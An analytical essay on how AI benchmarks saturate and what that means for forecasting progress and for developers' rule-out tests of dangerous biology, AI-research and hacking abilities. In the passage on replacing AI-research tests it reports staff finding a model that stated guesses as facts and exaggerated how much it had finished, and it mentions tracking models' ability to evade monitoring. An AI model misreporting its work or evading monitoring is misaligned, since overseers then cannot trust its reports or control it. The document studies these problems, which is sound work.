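The model's log-odds of a correct answer on the old test are ln 9, or about 2.2, so its ability is 2.2 units above the test's difficulty. On the new test, the log-odds are −2.2. The new test is therefore about 4.4 units harder, and a forecaster can place models that took only one of the tests on the same scale.

The link is only as good as the scores behind it. The next table shows what happens if luck or a few wrong answer keys have pushed both scores two points too far from the middle:

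| Shared model's scores (old test, new test) | Estimated distance | Distance after correcting both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.8 units | 0.6 units |
| 90%, 10% | 4.4 units | 4.0 units |
| 99%, 1% | 9.2 units | 7.0 units |

With scores of 99% and 1%, narrowing the gap between the scores by four points reduces the estimated distance between the tests by more than two units. Unless some model scores in the middle range on both tests, we learn little more than that the new test is much harder. One shared model also isn't enough to determine how steep each curve is. If a = 2 for the new test, the scores of 90% and 10% put the tests only 3.3 units apart.

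Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used many overlapping tests instead of a single pair. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The formula depends only on differences between abilities and difficulties, so they set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. An easy test and a very hard one don't need to share a mid-range model if tests of intermediate difficulty connect them.

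On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fitting program did not use release dates, so the fairly steady trend was not built into the method.

Ho and colleagues also checked how well the trend would have worked as a forecast. A straight line through the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They deliberately chose a difficult starting point, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. A small error from that starting point is a better result than most of the single-test forecasts achieved, though they made this forecast after the fact.

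### What the Epoch index can and can't show

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method with regularly updated data and a different numerical scale. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025.

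The index can reveal a change of pace that separate tests would hide. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, and METR's time horizon accelerated later that year. But when Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

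The agreement with METR is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers have concentrated on such tasks. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that progress had not accelerated on one of them, WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that developers have not focused their recent training on working under such restrictions.

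Linking doesn't remove the problem at the top of the scale either. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 has a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends 4.4 points above the score but only 2.5 below. We would expect a lopsided interval like this if few tests were hard enough to show how good the model was. Hardly any models do well on the newest tests, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those tests are.

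The assumption that one number can describe a model is also only roughly true. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If designers replace image tests with coding tests, the index can shift in Anthropic's favour without any change in the models. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in the index.

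Forecasters should be careful about using the index to make practical predictions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models, which lead the index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch AI index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few scores connect these benchmarks to the public data, so a point on one index is not equivalent to a point on the other.

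### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so it doesn't have to estimate difficulty from models' scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

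| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of everything a person does in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed also knew little about each project beforehand, so someone familiar with the work would usually be faster.

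Measuring tasks by how long they take humans suits forecasters because designers can add longer tasks without changing the unit, so in principle a harder test extends the old record instead of replacing it. That works only if a tenfold increase in human time always means the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's usual chart shows them as equal steps. A forecaster who ignores this could mistake quick gains on an easy part of the scale for an acceleration in AI progress.

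The speed of the trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

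METR has been open about running out of hard tasks. When it released an expanded task set on 29 January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that the set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated". In a March post, METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one statistical mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons by less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

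For example, only 19 of the software tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that range is equivalent to more than a year of progress.

Longer tasks are hard to produce. METR had hoped MirrorCode would help, but its programs differed too much from the existing tasks. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks measure the same thing as short ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months can be split into smaller pieces. If AI agents can divide work this way, a model that handles two-week tasks might also handle much longer ones, and the time horizon would stop being a useful measure of difficulty.

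METR's latest update, published in November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

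The new tasks make the test more relevant to real research, but they complicate the forecast. The times people take on the longest tasks are estimates, and a change in the trend could come from the growing share of judgement tasks. Forecasters would need separate trends for tasks that a program can mark and tasks that it can't to tell this effect apart from a real slowdown.

### Pretraining loss as a measure without a test ceiling

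Developers can also track progress without asking models any questions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a sample of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is exp(loss), so developers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

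In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (22 November 2026), proposed using this measure to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central idea, that developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

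OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, one year of the later improvement would have taken about seven years. The sample has no answer key that could contain errors and no maximum score that models could reach. Because the sample stayed the same, the record has no breaks.

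An unbroken record still doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Extending the 2022–2025 trend would have badly underestimated progress in 2026. The loss also has a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Two others are that the measure is hard to compare between companies and that it leaves out progress made after pretraining.

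The comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the −ln pᵢ terms add up to 800 for each. If the passage is 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,250 for the other, their losses are 0.80 and 0.64. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any agreed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem, but companies would still need to use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could easily assemble that text.

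A more serious problem for forecasters is that anyone who watched only the loss would have missed some of the fastest measured progress in AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. In the same period, the Epoch index accelerated, and models went from failing most of the hard mathematics and coding tests to passing many of them.

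Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

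The first drawback is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on the index, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives another example, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses are roughly equal but whose index scores differ by 22 points.

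The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by making the loss worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter "Z" has an infinite loss on any text containing one, because ln 0 is minus infinity, yet it could still be very capable. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

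The last two drawbacks would affect forecasts mainly if a limit were in force, since developers would then have a reason to manipulate the number or change how they train. The first already affects forecasts, because even a perfect prediction of next year's loss would not reveal what models could do. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. Kaplan therefore wants developers to also track finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Measuring these requires tests, which models may also saturate.

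### How each response affects a forecast

A harder version of a benchmark disrupts the record of progress least when its range of difficulty overlaps with the old version's. GPT-4o scored 89% on MMLU and 73% on MMLU-Pro, so the two tests can be roughly linked. ARC-AGI-3 is much harder to link to ARC-AGI-2, because the leading models started near zero on it and the scoring rule changed. When the leading models are at the top of one test and the bottom of the other, designers can use smaller models that score in the middle of both, and should run them before abandoning the old test. This assumes that the same tasks are difficult for small and large models, which designers can check by testing several model families.

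Correcting a test's questions changes old scores as well as new ones, so forecasters need earlier models' scores on the corrected version. Designers who have kept those models' answers can often re-mark them easily. Without those scores, an increase caused by the correction looks like progress, as it may in the FrontierMath scores from 2026. But corrections have a lasting benefit for forecasting because they show the highest achievable score, which forecasters need to estimate progress near the top of the scale.

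A fixed hidden set is the best of the five choices for a long record because the questions stay the same and models are less likely to improve by memorizing them. It will eventually saturate like any other test, but the curve until then will be easier to trust. Replacing hidden questions on a schedule gives up some of this advantage. Designers can link each month's test to the previous one through the questions the two tests share, but every link adds a little error. If the monthly errors are independent and of equal size, the error after a year is about 3.5 times as large as after one month.

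Adversarial collection keeps only the questions that certain models get wrong, so those models' scores on the new test are too low. This makes early progress look too fast. Forecasters should leave those models out of the trend and out of any link to an older test.

Forecasters lose little when designers retire a benchmark if the leading models have already reached its ceiling, because further scores from those models would add almost no information. They lose more if nobody can run the test any more, because weaker models could still be scored on both the old test and its successors to link the results. If designers retire a test because it is faulty, forecasters have to decide whether to correct its past scores, give them less weight or leave them out.

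## What a passed test of dangerous abilities allows a developer to conclude

Forecasters can often repair a break in the record of benchmark scores afterwards, by regrading old answers or linking tests through models that took both, but a developer has to decide whether a finished model is dangerous before releasing it. Many developers rely on rule-out tests, where failing suggests the model is safe and passing raises concern. If harmless models also pass, a pass no longer helps the developer tell them apart from dangerous ones.

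### The arithmetic of a rule-out test

Suppose that a developer puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. The meaning of a pass then depends on how often harmless models pass. For 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous, the expected results are:

| Harmless models' pass rate | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
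|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 99 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 11% | 1.1% |

If few harmless models pass a test, a fail nearly rules out danger and a pass is a serious warning. If most harmless models pass, a pass barely raises the chance that a model is dangerous, but the developer no longer has the evidence of safety it had when its earlier models failed the test.

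The same calculation in terms of odds shows why more tests of this kind don't help much:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of dangerous models / pass rate of harmless models)

The ratio in brackets is 9.9 in the first row and 1.1 in the second. Five independent passes with a ratio of 1.1 would raise the chance of danger from 10% to only about 15%. Real tests overlap, so the developer would usually learn even less from five passes.

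Nobody can measure the 99%, because nobody has a hundred models known to be dangerous. Designers have to argue for it, usually by choosing a task that any dangerous model must be able to do. The figure also depends on elicitation, since a capable model will fail if it refuses the questions or has too little time. If poor elicitation lets only 80% of dangerous models pass, and harmless models pass 10% of the time, a model that fails has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, about twenty times the chance when 99% of dangerous models pass.

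### Biology tests that models now pass

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 abilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It has CB-2 abilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it has in mind a team with millions of dollars, a pool of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, and harm at least as great as that of COVID-19.

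Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the model's results on the company's automated biology tests. Each test has a mark at which Anthropic considers the result notable:

| Test | Mark | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions that include images) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Long virology project, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
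| Long virology project, task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Evading the safety screening of DNA orders | all criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting a property of virus shells relevant to therapy | the score of a specialised protein model | above the mark |

A score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the test is not saturated in the usual sense and can still track progress. But it stopped being useful for ruling out danger once models passed the mark, which is far below the maximum score. Small differences in its scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the test's settings, Claude Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 to four points behind.

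Older question sets have similar limits. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and LAB-Bench consists of practical questions about biology research. A model that does badly on them probably lacks knowledge that a dangerous model would have, but a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a long laboratory project, in which one unnoticed mistake can ruin months of work.

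The model scored far below the threshold on the DNA-screening test, but that result can't rule out danger. Anthropic doubts that the test is valid, because the automatic grader may reject approaches that could work and accept some that would not function biologically. The company plans to drop the test.

Anthropic (2026) described the general problem in February, when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity", which we would expect from the second row of the first table. A developer in this position can treat the threshold as crossed, build a harder test, run trials with people or rely on expert judgement.

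### Treating the threshold as crossed

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a wide range of biology tests, including LAB-Bench, virology questions and trials with people. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so in May 2025 it released the model under its "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution. These include stronger protection against theft of the model and programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

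The case for this choice is that unneeded safeguards cost the developer money and block some legitimate work, whereas releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. Even an 11% chance of that justifies precautions that a company can afford, and Anthropic found that it could introduce these at reasonable cost. It still treats its leading models as having CB-1 abilities, though it doesn't claim to have proved that they do.

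Precaution is harder to defend as a general rule. Anthropic expects that no company could put some of the safeguards for higher thresholds in place alone. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it acknowledges that a decision made because the evidence was unclear is a weak argument for doing so.

Anthropic does not treat every passed test this way. In a simulated online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it doesn't settle what the company should do, and in biology similar uncertainty led to stronger safeguards.

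### Building a harder test

A harder test can again distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, at least for a while. Anthropic tried this for the CB-2 threshold with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The main task is to model and design RNA sequences, and 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology have attempted it. The other task is to predict a property of virus shells. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark for this second task using only its own knowledge, but Anthropic calls the ability "necessary but insufficient" for designing new virus shells. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence that the model has crossed CB-2.

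The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, argues for more tests of this kind. The reviewers expect evaluations by human experts to become impractical as models improve faster, and they are concerned that Anthropic had added no automated CB-2 test since May 2026. They want new tests to target the steps that now prevent people from causing catastrophic harm.

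The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic gave the model too little compute on the RNA task. People had two to three hours. The model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which cost about $50. The reviewers assume such specialists earn $150 to $250 an hour, so two hours of a person's work would cost $300 to $500. If a larger budget would raise the score, the current result underestimates what a well-funded team could get from the model.

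Even with generous budgets, making a test harder causes more harmless models to fail, but also some dangerous ones. If only 80% of dangerous models pass, the 2.4% risk calculated earlier remains, however good the elicitation. A rule-out test therefore has to stay easy enough that failing it is convincing evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, whereas an ordinary benchmark can be as hard as its designers like because it only needs to separate the leading models.

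### Running trials with people

Trials measure more directly whether people can do more with a model than without it, which is what the thresholds are about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models and the others could use only the internet. The share who completed a core set of tasks did not differ significantly between the groups, at 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

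The trial's result is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. If the novices were split evenly, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also can't show what a trained team could do, so it is relevant to CB-1 but hardly at all to CB-2.

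Trials are also slow. Anthropic, which supported a large laboratory trial, considers the evidence still ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. A negative result then applies to models the developer no longer needs to decide about. A positive result would stay relevant longer, since a newer model is likely to be at least as helpful.

Exercises on paper are faster. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease expert scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without one beat one of the expert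 teams on every measure.

The result is some evidence of danger, because CB-2 concerns this kind of substitution for rare expertise. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it contributed, and five teams are too few to estimate a small difference. The participants also did not have to make the plans work in a laboratory.

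### Relying on expert judgement

Anthropic based its CB-2 decision mainly on what experts saw when they worked with the model. Biologists and chemists developed harmful scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. The experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misreported published findings. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a leading specialist.

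The argument for this method is that experts can notice failures an automated test would never measure, such as a plan that ignores how much laboratory space a team has. We also learn little from a fixed set of questions about whether a model would ask the right question itself.

The outside reviewers agree that the model probably had not crossed CB-2, but they object to how much the decision depends on a few people. Only three experts assessed the model's help with chemistry; two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the other rated it 0. Small panels can easily miss a rare but important strength. If a model could give a world-class insight to one expert in three, a panel of three would miss it about 30% of the time, and a panel of ten about 2% of the time.

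The experts may also have underestimated the model. Most of them used an earlier version trained without refusals, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found were somewhat worse in that version than in the final one. The reviewers add that Anthropic disclosed no independent pre-release check of its biology conclusions, although METR had examined the model's ability to do AI research.

Anthropic combined expert judgement with precaution. It applied wider biology safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than the CB-1 label alone would have required, which reduced the harm a mistake could cause.

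### Replacing the tests of AI research

Anthropic has another threshold for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which might make progress too fast for safeguards to keep up. The company used to test for this partly with automated research tasks that had human baselines. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks, and Anthropic did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1.

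Losing these tests reduced Anthropic's confidence before it changed the company's decision. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, it still assessed the risk as low, but with less confidence than in its earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

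Anthropic's main replacement is an internal test called CoBench. The model is given the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at a past moment, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't replace them.

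This is a proper rule-out test, because Anthropic has published the 85% threshold before any model has reached it. Finding the cause of a fault is also much closer to real research than a short, self-contained exercise. But the threshold is a judgement, and outsiders can't inspect the problems. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 carried out shorter investigations on the same budget. If so, the score partly reflects how the model used its budget as well as what it could do.

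Anthropic gives more weight to its own experience of using the model. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished and failed to check important claims. These faults are good reasons to believe that the model could not replace senior researchers, but they are less helpful for judging whether thousands of copies, supervised by those researchers, could greatly speed up their work.

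### How the AI-research threshold changed

While its tests were losing their value, Anthropic also revised the threshold itself several times:

| Date | Ability or pace that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems |
| February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
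| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must be twice as productive |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that the company observes or expects |

The April clarification matters because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, since limited computing power or slow experiments may still hold the work back. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so their combined growth is ninefold. If the rate doubled, one year would bring two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

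A test of a single model cannot establish that all the conditions in the July wording are met. The pace of progress must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

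Even measuring pace is difficult. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. If the index normally rose by 12 points a year, it would rise three points in three months at the normal pace and six at double that pace. Some errors cancel when a company compares two of its own models, but with intervals this wide, a three-point difference would be hard to detect in a single release.

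### Crossing a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. The unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the unpublished indicators.

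No available method can reliably tell 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depended on how Anthropic handled uncertainty. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A day later, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

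Anthropic then reached two conclusions that seem to conflict, both quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

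The two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. A model that can't replace Anthropic's researchers may still be part of a process that will soon double the pace of progress.

The argument for deciding based on expected results is that benchmark trends show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier amendment to the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. A threshold based only on observed results could therefore trigger safeguards too late.

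This leaves outsiders unable to check the decision against a score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't identify those models or give their expected dates. METR had seen much of the redacted evidence and was still very uncertain how to interpret it. A forecast can be a good reason to act early, but no one can learn whether it was right unless Anthropic publishes at least its expected results and dates.

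Meeting the threshold also has less definite consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Its policy lists stricter measures for the whole industry, including security that can resist most state-backed thieves, but the company does not commit to adopting those measures unilaterally.

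### What the companies' frameworks do with a passed test

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tried to link test results more clearly to next steps. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a preset mark on an automated test may have crossed a threshold. An internal advisory group then decides whether it has, or asks for slower investigations such as expert trials and laboratory studies. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert levels meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical ability. An alert leads to a response plan.

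Both companies therefore treat a pass as a reason to investigate, which suits a rule-out test. But once every new model passes, the test no longer helps them decide which models to investigate. They then have to rely on trials and experts, as Anthropic does. Anthropic is more open about this difficulty. It now admits that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong overall case for safety instead. That approach can still work after any one test is saturated, but it gives the company more freedom to decide what counts as a strong case.

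In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios. The company treated missing evidence of safety as a reason for delay. A saturated test can never provide proof of danger, so if OpenAI had required such proof before delaying, the release would have gone ahead.

### Do new tests move the goalposts?

A sceptic could argue that whenever a model passes a test, the developer declares the test too easy and brings in another. On this view, no result ever shows that a model is dangerous, so the developer can keep releasing models.

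Developers can reply that they set the old thresholds low on purpose. A test meant to rule out danger must flag nearly every dangerous model, so it will also flag some harmless ones. Anthropic documented this intention in an early version of its policy, which called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, so that its tests would flag a model before it became dangerous. In October 2024, however, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide this buffer, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence.

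The reply is convincing for the biology tests. Scoring higher than the average expert on virology questions was never good evidence that a model could guide a weapons project, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it could no longer rule out that ability. The reply is less convincing for the influence test, where a pass led only to the label "inconclusive". A developer that sets a low threshold as a warning should also say beforehand what it will do when a model reaches it.

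The reply does not cover changes to the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" those who pose a threat, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the later system card for Mythos 5 (a copy appears as *Claude Fable 5*), Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On an ordinary reading, that would have met the old threshold.

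Anthropic said it raised the threshold to track the real danger more closely. This aim is reasonable, because the earlier wording, "significantly help", could include saving an expert a few weeks of reading, while the shortage of top specialists may be what prevents new weapons. The wider safeguards on Mythos 5 also count in the company's favour. But a company that raises a threshold just as its models reach it can expect suspicion. Anthropic could answer much of that suspicion by continuing to report whether each model meets the earlier wording.

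The AI-research threshold is a partial counterexample. Anthropic included expected progress in the threshold, which made it possible to cross it sooner, and announced in November that it had done so. A company that always changed its criteria to avoid a finding would be unlikely to do that while preparing to sell shares. A sceptic has a better argument about the consequences, because Anthropic had decided in February, before it met the threshold, not to commit on its own to the strictest measures.

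## Tests of hacking ability: from puzzles to simulated company networks

Hacking tests can come much closer to the dangerous act than biology tests can, because designers can safely let an AI model break into computers they have set up for the purpose, but nobody can safely let one make a pathogen. In about two years, designers went from short security puzzles to simulated company networks, and in late 2026 two models beat the hardest of these networks the first time its designers used it.

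### Cybench: puzzles from hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for a weakness in a small practice system and use it to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. Marking is simple because a program only has to compare the model's answer with the flag. The researchers also wrote a working solution for every task and rerun the solutions automatically, so a model shouldn't fail because a task is impossible.

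The designers rated each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team in the contest took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a demanding human baseline, since every other team was slower, but it doesn't depend on which models fail. The solve times also predicted the first results well. None of the eight models tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, unless it had help with the intermediate steps, while most attempts at the shorter tasks succeeded. The hardest task had taken people 136 times as long as the hardest one a model solved, so the benchmark had plenty of room to measure better models.

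Zhang and colleagues expected Cybench "to remain relevant for years to come". Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the security firm Armadin had dismissed public hacking tests as "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. Armadin's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin benefits from advertising this result, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that puzzle tests may be approaching saturation.

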